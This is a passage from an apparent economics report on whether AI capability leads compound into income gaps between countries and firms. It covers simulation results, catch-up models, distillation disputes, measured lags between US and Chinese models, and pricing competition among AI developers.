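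| $\mu$ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

With $\beta$ at 0.2, for example, a twofold lead in deployment widens the technology lead by about 15 percent a year. The minimum in the first equation means an economy learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run. If the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, the last term of the second equation pulls deployment back.

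Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital. A leader with technology twice as good and an effective workforce one and a half times as large per person has about 2.2 times the follower's income at first. The extra productivity then attracts investment that raises the ratio to three. If capital adjusts slowly, this takes years, which gives the follower some time to respond.

Sytsma based some of the ranges on earlier technologies. The range for how fast the technology gap closes comes from estimates that research knowledge loses around 15 percent of its value a year. The deployment range draws on smartphone adoption, which rose from 10 to 50 percent in about four years, and the hardware range draws on how long chip factories and data centers take to build. Sytsma had nothing comparable to measure for $\beta$ and $\rho$, so their ranges run from no effect to a very strong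 one.

### How a lead comes to feed on itself

When the head start ends, $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ fade to zero. What happens afterwards depends on the feedbacks. The size of the original lead affects only how far apart the economies are when the head start ends.

The simplest route to divergence is self-improvement, which the model represents as a positive $\lambda_x$. The leader's better technology helps it improve technology faster than the follower can copy. At $\lambda_x = 0.1$, the logarithmic gap doubles about every seven years even if deployment adds nothing, so a 1.5-fold lead becomes 2.25-fold in that time. At $\lambda_x = 0.5$, the gap doubles about every 17 months.

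The deployment–learning loop can widen a lead even if $\lambda_x$ is negative. When hardware is plentiful, the gap grows if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z.$$

Suppose the technology gap closes at 0.14 a year, which alone would halve it in five years, and the deployment gap closes at 0.20 a year. The right-hand side is then 0.028. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.010, so the follower catches up. The feedback still makes catching up much slower, and in the long run the gaps take about 11 years to halve.

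If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.2, their product is 0.040 and the gap widens. One unit of technology gap sustains $0.2/0.20$, or one unit, of deployment gap, the level at which new deployment just replaces what the follower makes up. That deployment gap in turn sustains $0.2/0.14$, or about 1.4 units, of technology gap, which is more than the original unit. But the gap grows slowly. The logarithmic gap takes about 21 years to double, by which time a leader with a 30 percent advantage would have a 69 percent advantage. Sytsma's definition treats this as the same kind of regime as a runaway lead, although the follower would have decades to respond.

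Scarce hardware changes the loop. Deployment can now grow only as fast as the leader adds chips, data centers and power, so the reinvestment loop takes over. If capital adjusts quickly, the gap grows when

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu),$$

with both terms on the right negative. Sytsma scaled $\mu$ so that 0.01 corresponds to putting an extra 1 percent of GDP a year into AI infrastructure. Keep $\lambda_x$ at −0.14 and $\beta$ at 0.2, and let the hardware gap close at 0.20 a year. At 5 percent of GDP, the left side is 0.010 and the right side 0.021, so the gap closes. At 10 percent, the left side is 0.020 and the right side 0.014, so it widens, though the logarithmic gap needs about 30 years to double. The upper figure is the top of Sytsma's range and represents something like wartime mobilization. Spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 was about 0.4 percent of world GDP.

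Hardware scarcity therefore slows the leader but also protects it, because the leader can outspend the follower on the one input both are short of. Sytsma built an example to show that a lead could run away without self-improvement, with all three gaps closing at 0.2 a year but $\beta$ and $\rho$ at 0.9. With unlimited hardware, the logarithmic gap in this example would double about once a year. If hardware is the limit and 10 percent of GDP goes into expanding it, doubling takes about four and a half years, which gives the follower more time.

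When hardware is plentiful, slow capital markets help the follower by delaying the point at which a lead in technology becomes a lead in income, but they do not stop the lead in technology from growing.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing each uncertain parameter at random from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly.

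The economies converged in about 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on these settings. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs, the economies diverged more mildly, and the leader's income ended at an average of 1.3 times the follower's.

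A longer head start barely changed how often the economies converged, but it made extreme outcomes more common. With slow capital, the share of runs reaching the hundredfold gap rose from 39 percent after a three-month head start to 58 percent after a two-year one. At the top of the range, a two-year head start gives the leader more than a sevenfold advantage in technology before any feedback.

Self-improvement was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached it without self-improvement, 80 of them through the reinvestment loop and two through the deployment–learning loop alone. Sytsma explains that growing deployment usually hits a hardware limit, and reinvestment then takes over. In his essay on the study, he gives a median time to the gap of about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about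 three years.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after falling behind. In each run that had reached the hundredfold gap, the follower responded when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's. One response, "full-stack denial", represented measures such as tight export controls that slow the leader's research and make hardware harder to expand. The other, "ecosystem containment", limited the leader's access to third markets. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each response kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

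| Response at a fivefold gap | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Strong denial does poorly against self-improvement partly because the model assumes it has only a small effect. It lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, for example from 0.30 to 0.24, which means the logarithmic gap doubles every 2.9 years instead of every 2.3. A policy that cut the leader's feedback by more, or sped up copying, would do better in the same model.

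The good results without self-improvement also call for caution, because they come from only about 80 runs and a run counts as a success even if the response only delays the hundredfold gap past year 20. The median run without self-improvement reached that gap after 14.5 years, so a delay of six years is often enough. However, Sytsma finds that denial can make the gap start shrinking again, and strong denial left the final gap below fiftyfold in 86 percent of these runs.

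Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, which fits the runs with self-improvement better than the others. With self-improvement, strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if it began early and much less often if it began later. In the other runs, strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial at the same fivefold gap, and it lost little of its effect when the follower waited somewhat longer.

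### Why the shares are not probabilities

The simulations show which outcomes the model can produce across a wide range of assumptions, but not how likely each outcome is. Sytsma gave every value in a range the same chance, and the share of simulations ending in each outcome depends on that choice.

Sytsma draws $\lambda_x$ from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Values above zero cover 0.50 of the range's 0.80 width, so self-improvement is present in 62.5 percent of draws. In those draws, the model diverges whatever the other parameters are, because the deployment and hardware gaps can only slow the divergence. Most of the divergence in the results therefore comes from the limits Sytsma chose for $\lambda_x$.

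The counts allow a rough adjustment for different views of how likely self-improvement is. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs likely included self-improvement, and 1,942 of those (78 percent) reached the hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, 82 (5 percent) did. Someone who gave self-improvement a 20 percent chance and accepted everything else in the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 20 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent across all the simulations.

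The upper end of the range also assumes part of what the argument for concentration has to prove. Sytsma started from estimates that software progress has recently doubled the effective amount of compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and that automating AI research would make it about four times as fast. He then assumed that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speedup survives copying as a lasting gap:

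$$0.25\times0.5\times(4-1)\times1.4\approx0.53.$$

In the calculation, only the leader automates its research. If the follower does too, most of the difference disappears, and the leader keeps only the gains from automating earlier or better. The model does not determine whether the follower automates.

The ranges for $\beta$ and $\rho$ also favor divergence. Mid-range draws of 0.5 for each give a product of 0.25, while $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ can be at most 0.108 when both gaps close by themselves. With plentiful hardware, average feedback would therefore outweigh even the fastest diffusion in the ranges. Evidence on how much developers learn from deployment would help settle this more than further simulations would.

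It is harder to say which way the other simplifications bias the results. The model leaves out third countries, alliances, and trade in goods and services between the two economies. A follower that could rent the leader's AI might deploy it widely without matching the leader's technology, which would keep the income gap smaller. Sytsma notes that imports of AI-intensive products might benefit both sides but also weaken the follower's reasons to develop its own. The assumption that AI can replace people in every task tends to strengthen the loops that run through deployment, because extra AI adds less to the effective workforce while people still do much of the work.

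A model's assumptions can just as easily produce catch-up. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate China and the United States and find that China could catch up and perhaps partly overtake. They assume AI capability matures at a rate of 0.38 in China and 0.30 in the United States. They base the Chinese rate on the spread of internet use between 2001 and 2011, and set the American rate lower because fewer American organizations reported regular use of generative AI. Both rates rest on adoption data, which is weak evidence of which country will improve its models faster.

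### Whether distance helps or hurts a follower

In Sytsma's equations, catch-up closes each gap at a fixed percentage rate, however large the gap is. Sytsma acknowledges that catch-up might get stronger as the gap grows, because a follower further behind has more to copy. A gap that would otherwise grow without limit would then level off at a large but finite size.

The gap at which a lead stops growing depends on how strongly the lead feeds on itself. Suppose catch-up strengthens by 0.1 a year for each unit of logarithmic gap. A lead that at first feeds on itself at 0.03 a year stops growing at a gap of 0.3, when the leader is 35 percent ahead. A lead that starts at 0.3 a year stops at a gap of 3, a twentyfold advantage, so the limit may do little to help the follower.

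The idea of stronger catch-up from further behind is old. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner. In their model, technology in use, $A$, moves toward the best available technology, $T$, in proportion to the distance between them:

$$\dot A = c\,(T-A).$$

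Education raises $c$. If the frontier grows at a steady rate $g$, technology in use eventually grows at the same rate, and $T/A$ settles at $1+g/c$. The follower ends up a fixed proportion behind the frontier, and that proportion is larger when the frontier grows faster.

If $c$ is 4 percent a year and the frontier grows at 2 percent, the frontier settles at 1.5 times the follower's level, which puts the follower about 20 years behind. If the frontier's growth rises to 20 percent a year and $c$ stays the same, the ratio rises to 6 but the lag falls to about nine years.

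Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a similar rule for AI. The follower advances through its own research at speed $a$ and also closes a fraction $\delta$ of the capability gap each month by absorbing the leader's knowledge. If the leader advances at a steady speed $v$, the gap settles at

$$G^*=\frac{v-a}{\delta}.$$

Suppose the leader gains 3 points a month on some capability scale, the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The gap settles at 20 points. Both then gain 3 points a month, so the follower is 6.7 months behind. If AI doubles the speed of research on both sides, the gap grows to 40 points, but the lag is still 6.7 months. If AI doubles only the leader's speed, the gap grows to 50 points and the lag to 8.3 months. In this model, the lag stays below $1/\delta$, here ten months, however fast a steadily advancing leader moves.

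This is the clearest argument for expecting followers to stay close, but it depends on $\delta$ staying the same as the leader speeds up. Gan's value for $\delta$ is about 0.106, which comes from fitting the model to AI Futures Project forecasts in which the follower is about six months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lag because copying contributes less as the gap closes, leaving the follower to its own slower research. How quickly developers copy each other in practice would have to be measured separately.

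In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1997) derive a similar slowdown from the cost of copying. Followers catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing, but copying tends to become more expensive, which slows their growth. Discoveries in the leading economies determine long-run growth everywhere. Barro and Sala-i-Martin add that weak intellectual property rights leave leaders with too little reason to invent. Easy copying could therefore narrow a gap partly by slowing the leader.

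Being far behind can also make copying harder. A firm without trained staff, reliable power or modern machines may be unable to use an advanced method even if it has the instructions. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares Nelson and Phelps's rule with one in which catch-up weakens as the follower falls further behind. The table shows how much yearly growth a follower gets from catching up under these two rules and Sytsma's, each with a coefficient of 4 percent.

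| Catch-up growth is proportional to | Twofold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| The gap relative to the follower's level (Nelson and Phelps) | 4.0% | 396% |
| The logarithm of the ratio (Sytsma) | 2.8% | 18% |
| The gap relative to the leader's level (Benhabib and Spiegel) | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The rules predict nearly the same growth at a twofold gap, so it is hard to tell from data on close competitors which one is right, but their predictions differ widely at a hundredfold gap. Under the first rule, the follower's productivity would multiply about fivefold in a year, which is hard to believe of any economy. Under the last, catching up never adds more than 4 percentage points to the follower's growth rate, so a leader that innovates more than 4 points faster than the follower pulls away forever, even without a feedback loop.

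Suppose catching up can add at most 5 percentage points to a follower's annual growth, the follower's own innovation adds 1 point, and the leader grows at 3 percent a year. The follower settles at 60 percent of the leader's level. If AI raises the leader's growth to 7 percent and does nothing for the follower, the follower can grow at most 6 percent a year, and its level relative to the leader's declines toward zero. If AI adds as much to the follower's own innovation as to the leader's, the follower stays at 60 percent.

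Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two rules on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the results favored the rule in which being far behind makes catching up harder. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel point out that this isn't a formal test, since they estimated the threshold from the same data. They also found that countries could escape the trap. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

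For AI, the equivalent of schooling might be chips, electricity and people who can put models to use. The major developers have all of these and are probably well above any such threshold, but poorer countries might not be. AI could therefore produce a close race among the leading developers and a growing gap between them and everyone else.

### How followers overtake

In the catch-up models, a follower draws closer to a leader that keeps advancing but doesn't normally pass it. Yet leading countries have been overtaken many times in history, and *Leapfrogging* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1991) offers an explanation. Occasionally a major new technology appears that at first works no better than the old one does for experienced users. The leading country has the most experience with the old technology, so it has no reason to switch. A lagging country has less to give up, and its lower wages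 let it enter the market with the new methods. If these eventually prove more productive, the lagging country takes the lead.

Self-improvement could make this kind of reversal rarer. A leader whose AI can test many new methods cheaply can pursue the new approach alongside the old one, and may discover the new one itself. Low wages also help a follower less when AI does more of the work, though cheap electricity or chips could take their place. The leader's weak point would then be its hardware. If a new approach to AI needed different chips or far fewer of them, a leader that had spent years of income on the old kind would be much less protected than the reinvestment loop suggests.

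## How followers catch up: copying, open models and measured lags

The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether recursive self-improvement protects a lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, GPT-6 trains GPT-7, and GPT-7 trains GPT-8. A rival then buys access to GPT-8 from OpenAI and has it train GPT-9. The rival now has the best model without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

To train GPT-9, the rival would need more than a subscription to GPT-8. It would need compute, both for the final run and for the experiments before it. It would also need know-how that GPT-8's answers may not contain, such as how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one training run. And OpenAI would have to let a competitor use GPT-8 heavily enough to do the research.

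Even then, the rival would not necessarily take the lead. If GPT-8 can build GPT-9 for a rival, it can also build it for OpenAI, which had GPT-8 first and probably has more compute. The rival could stay close behind at low cost this way, but it would get ahead only if it had better ideas or more compute, or if OpenAI slowed down.

OpenAI could also keep GPT-8 for its own researchers and sell only GPT-7 or products that GPT-8 helped make. Or it could cap usage, which would hurt a rival running thousands of AI researchers much more than an ordinary customer. Withholding a model means giving up revenue, so a leader might only delay the release.

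Even a short delay matters if progress is fast. Suppose each generation takes six months to build, and the leader waits three months before selling it. If a rival with equal compute starts building GPT-9 when GPT-8 goes on sale, it finishes three months after the leader, or half a generation behind. If AI cuts the building time to two months and the leader still waits three, the rival is still three months behind, but that is now a generation and a half.

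### What reaches followers

Followers usually have much less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). To keep up, such developers have to get more out of each chip, but a method narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. For example, if both sides adopt a method that halves costs, a leader with ten times as much compute keeps the same advantage.

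Published research gives followers methods, and learning that something works can be almost as useful. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers had similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came close to reproducing it.

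Papers often leave out engineering details and failed attempts, so followers still have to find out for themselves what works. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Leaders also read followers' papers, so publication helps both sides.

Researchers who change jobs take unwritten know-how with them, including which approaches failed. They can't take the chips, and what they know goes out of date faster as progress speeds up. Leaders can also hire from followers, and they pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But the United States may be less attractive to researchers than it was. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017.

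Followers can run, modify and further train an open-weight model, but they often don't get the data and code that produced it, which they would need to build the next one from scratch. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter article, passes on the explanation that Chinese laboratories keep up because DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others do the later stages of training themselves. If so, the other laboratories' progress depends heavily on DeepSeek continuing to publish. Developers do change their minds about publishing, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently leaned toward closed releases.

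Stolen weights would also give a follower a complete model, possibly one the leader has never released. Whitfill's argument would therefore still apply to theft if the leader withheld its model. The thief would still need hardware to run the model and would have to work out how to build its successor. A stolen model becomes more valuable as AI becomes able to do more of that work.

Falling costs spread older capabilities to nearly everyone. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. This helps people who want to use AI more than it helps developers trying to reach the frontier, which has since advanced.

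### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. The follower sends the stronger model (the teacher) many questions and trains its own model (the student) to give similar answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

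Reuters found this and many other cases in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of compute because they pay for the answer to a difficult question once and can then reuse it in training.

The ability a student model gains depends on its size and the task. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of several sizes on R1's outputs. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. On MATH, an easier test, even the smallest student scored 83.9 percent, compared with R1's 97.3.

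Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, are enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold. That is probably too little to offset a tenfold disadvantage, though the savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. Distillation can't fully replace reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to build and run that stage of training.

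OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing models on their models' outputs. These terms are hard to enforce because, as *DistillGuard* (2026) points out, a query meant for distillation looks the same as an ordinary one. A provider can make its answers less useful for training by altering them or leaving out information, but this may also make them worse for paying customers.

### The dispute over Chinese models

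In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around regional blocks, they allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", and their developers shared premium subscriptions.

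The agencies consider distillation the core of how these companies develop AI. They allege that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the distilled data cost.

Some details don't fit the claim that distillation explains DeepSeek's breakthrough. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Those two came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1, so they can only have helped with later versions. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed from the start.

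China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson calls distillation a common, neutral technique, adds that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, who had not read the American reports, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). At talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

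Most of this defense is about whether distillation is legitimate, and fewer people have addressed how much it helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

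The compute figures are consistent with both views. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the time between the releases accounts for a factor of about 1.7. After allowing for Kimi's slightly lower score, a factor of about five remains unexplained. Distillation might account for most of it, but so might Moonshot's own ideas or training aimed at the benchmarks.

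The answer matters because the same lag can result from different mixtures of copying and original research. In Gan's catch-up rule, with the leader advancing at a steady speed, the lag settles at

$$\text{lag}=\frac{1-a/v}{\delta},$$

where $a/v$ is the follower's own research speed relative to the leader's and $\delta$ is again the monthly rate of copying. A seven-month lag fits a follower that does research at a third of the leader's speed and closes 9.5 percent of the gap each month by copying. It fits equally well if the follower works at 80 percent of the leader's speed and copying closes only 2.9 percent.

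If the leader stopped all copying, the first follower would fall another eight months behind every year, and the second only 2.4 months. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned of something like the first follower's situation. They thought relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

### How far behind followers are

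Epoch AI and two government bodies have measured the lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The table gives their main results from 2026.

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
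|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, general capability | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
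| Open-weight models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of comparisons using resampled benchmark scores. If it had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. The average gap in index scores was 8 points, more than six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so six months seems the better estimate.

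The measured lag depends even more on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI estimated each model's capability and each task's difficulty using a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. It found that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

V4 Pro and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in other programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44 percent.

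*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A plausible reason is that their developers train more aggressively for the public tests.

Some comparisons measure the gap in performance rather than time. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Models with similar scores can still be many months apart, as the mathematics competition shows.

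It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months from 2023 to October 2025 and by four months in early 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure of 6–7 months is higher, but it comes from different tests, so the gap may not have widened again.

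AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI cautions that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

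An early indication came from Kimi K3 in July. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but far behind the best American models' 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, the models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

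The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that these results support the distillation allegations. They might, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a company distilling them would collect few examples of advanced hacking. But a developer that had too little compute or had not trained its model for hacking could get the same results without distillation.

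A follower several months behind may still have a useful or dangerous model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Followers' models are often also cheaper to run. A long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

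### Unreleased models and faster progress

Public lags compare release dates, but the leader's researchers may have a newer model than its customers do. Anthropic was already polling its research staff about their work with Mythos Preview in March 2026, and its charts show a period of internal access before the release. The true lag between two developers is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. For example, if the public lag is seven months, and the leader held its model back for three months and the follower for one, the true lag is nine months.

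Few outsiders know how long these delays are, and they can change without notice. Leaders probably wait longer than developers of open-weight models, who have less to lose from an early release, so lags measured from public releases tend to understate how far behind followers are. Epoch AI gives another reason these lags may be too short. Its index includes only models with enough public benchmark results, but leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and those unreleased models matter most for recursive self-improvement.

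The ratio of leaders' capability to followers' can also grow while the lag in months shrinks. The midpoints of AISI's two ranges fell from 8 months to 5.5. If capability used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, as the length of tasks that models can complete has done, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 2.6. To keep it at 2.2, followers would have had to cut the lag to about 4.6 months. Hacking skills may not have followed the same doubling times, so these ratios are only illustrative.

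CAISI's scores measure the gap at one moment more directly. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

Copying also takes time that AI may not shorten much. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower knew how to reproduce a new model on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own, which might take three months. By then, the leader would be about 1.3 times as capable as the follower if capability doubled every seven months, and 2.8 times as capable if it doubled every two months.

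Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and limited domestic chip production. It also expects leaders to benefit from running more AI researchers than followers can, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026, it judged this advantage "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". Public measurements of the lag from then through October don't show the leaders' advantage growing sharply, though such a change would probably appear first in their unreleased models.

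## Competition among AI developers and who keeps the value

The third premise of the argument for concentration is that a lead in capability becomes a lead in income. For companies that sell AI, this depends on how much extra customers will pay for a model that competitors can match in about half a year.

### How rivals limit a leader's profit

A frontier model is expensive to train, but serving each additional customer costs little. When two companies sell similar models, each can win customers by undercutting the other, so the price falls toward the cost of serving an additional customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

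Suppose a leader's model is worth $100 a month to a typical customer, a follower's is worth $90, and each costs $10 a month to run. The follower can cut its price to $10, which would leave its customers $80 better off. The leader has to offer customers at least as much, so it can charge no more than $20. At that price it earns $10 a month per customer, which is the difference in value between the two models.

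| Value of leader's model | Value of follower's model | Leader's highest price | Leader's profit before training costs | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90 | $20 | $10 | $80 |
| $200 | $190 | $20 | $10 | $180 |
| $200 | $150 | $60 | $50 | $140 |
| $100 | $100 | $10 | $0 | $90 |

Both models are worth $100 more in the second row than in the first, and the customer gets the whole increase. The leader earns more only in the third row, where its lead is larger.

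The difference in value between the best model and a follower's depends on how far behind the follower is and how fast models improve. If the value of the best model rises by $5 a month and the follower is six months behind, the difference is $30. If progress becomes twice as fast and the lag stays the same, the difference is $60. Recursive self-improvement could therefore raise a leader's profit without lengthening its time lead, as long as customers value the extra capability. Many might not, since someone whose current model already summarizes email well has little reason to pay for a better one.

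Prices for a given level of capability can also fall within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 30. Sol matched Astra on a software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026).

### Forces that favor a few suppliers

Low prices can drive companies out of the market. In the first row of the table, the follower has no customers. If the leader has 20 million customers, its $10 a month comes to $2.4 billion a year. If each company spends $2 billion a year on training and research, the leader makes a small profit and the follower loses everything it spends. Once the follower's investors stop funding it, the leader can raise its price.

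An open-weight model limits how much the leading developer can charge, because it remains available even if the company that released it goes bankrupt. Suppose the leader's model is worth $100 a month to a user, while the best open-weight model is worth $60 and costs $10 to run. The user would come out $50 ahead with the open-weight model, so the leader can charge at most $50.

In 2024, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra saw both fierce competition and a risk of concentration in the AI industry. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their research from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counts 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4 by October of that year. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92 percent since March 2023. Some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models.

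The fixed costs of developing frontier models were rising fast. The compute used to train them had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years. When training costs grow faster than sales, the market has room for fewer developers. The developer of a general model can also earn money from programming, copyediting and medicine at once, while a specialized rival has to recover its costs from one of them.

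Chips, proprietary data and skilled researchers are scarce, and Korinek and Vipra note that early leaders had already secured large amounts of each. They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company that develops AI could deny rivals computing power or data, or use its strength in cloud services to win customers for its models.

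The deployment–learning loop could also strengthen a leader. It probably relies mainly on consumers' data, because developers generally don't train on business customers' data. OpenAI has by far the largest known audience, with 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, over 90% of them on the free version. But many people use several chatbots, so rivals can collect similar data. Chatbots also have weaker network effects than social media, where each person gains from having friends on the same service.

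The last force Korinek and Vipra describe is recursive self-improvement, which they call an "intelligence feedback loop". Unlike the others, it could widen the quality difference directly.

### Who owns the hardware and who has the revenue

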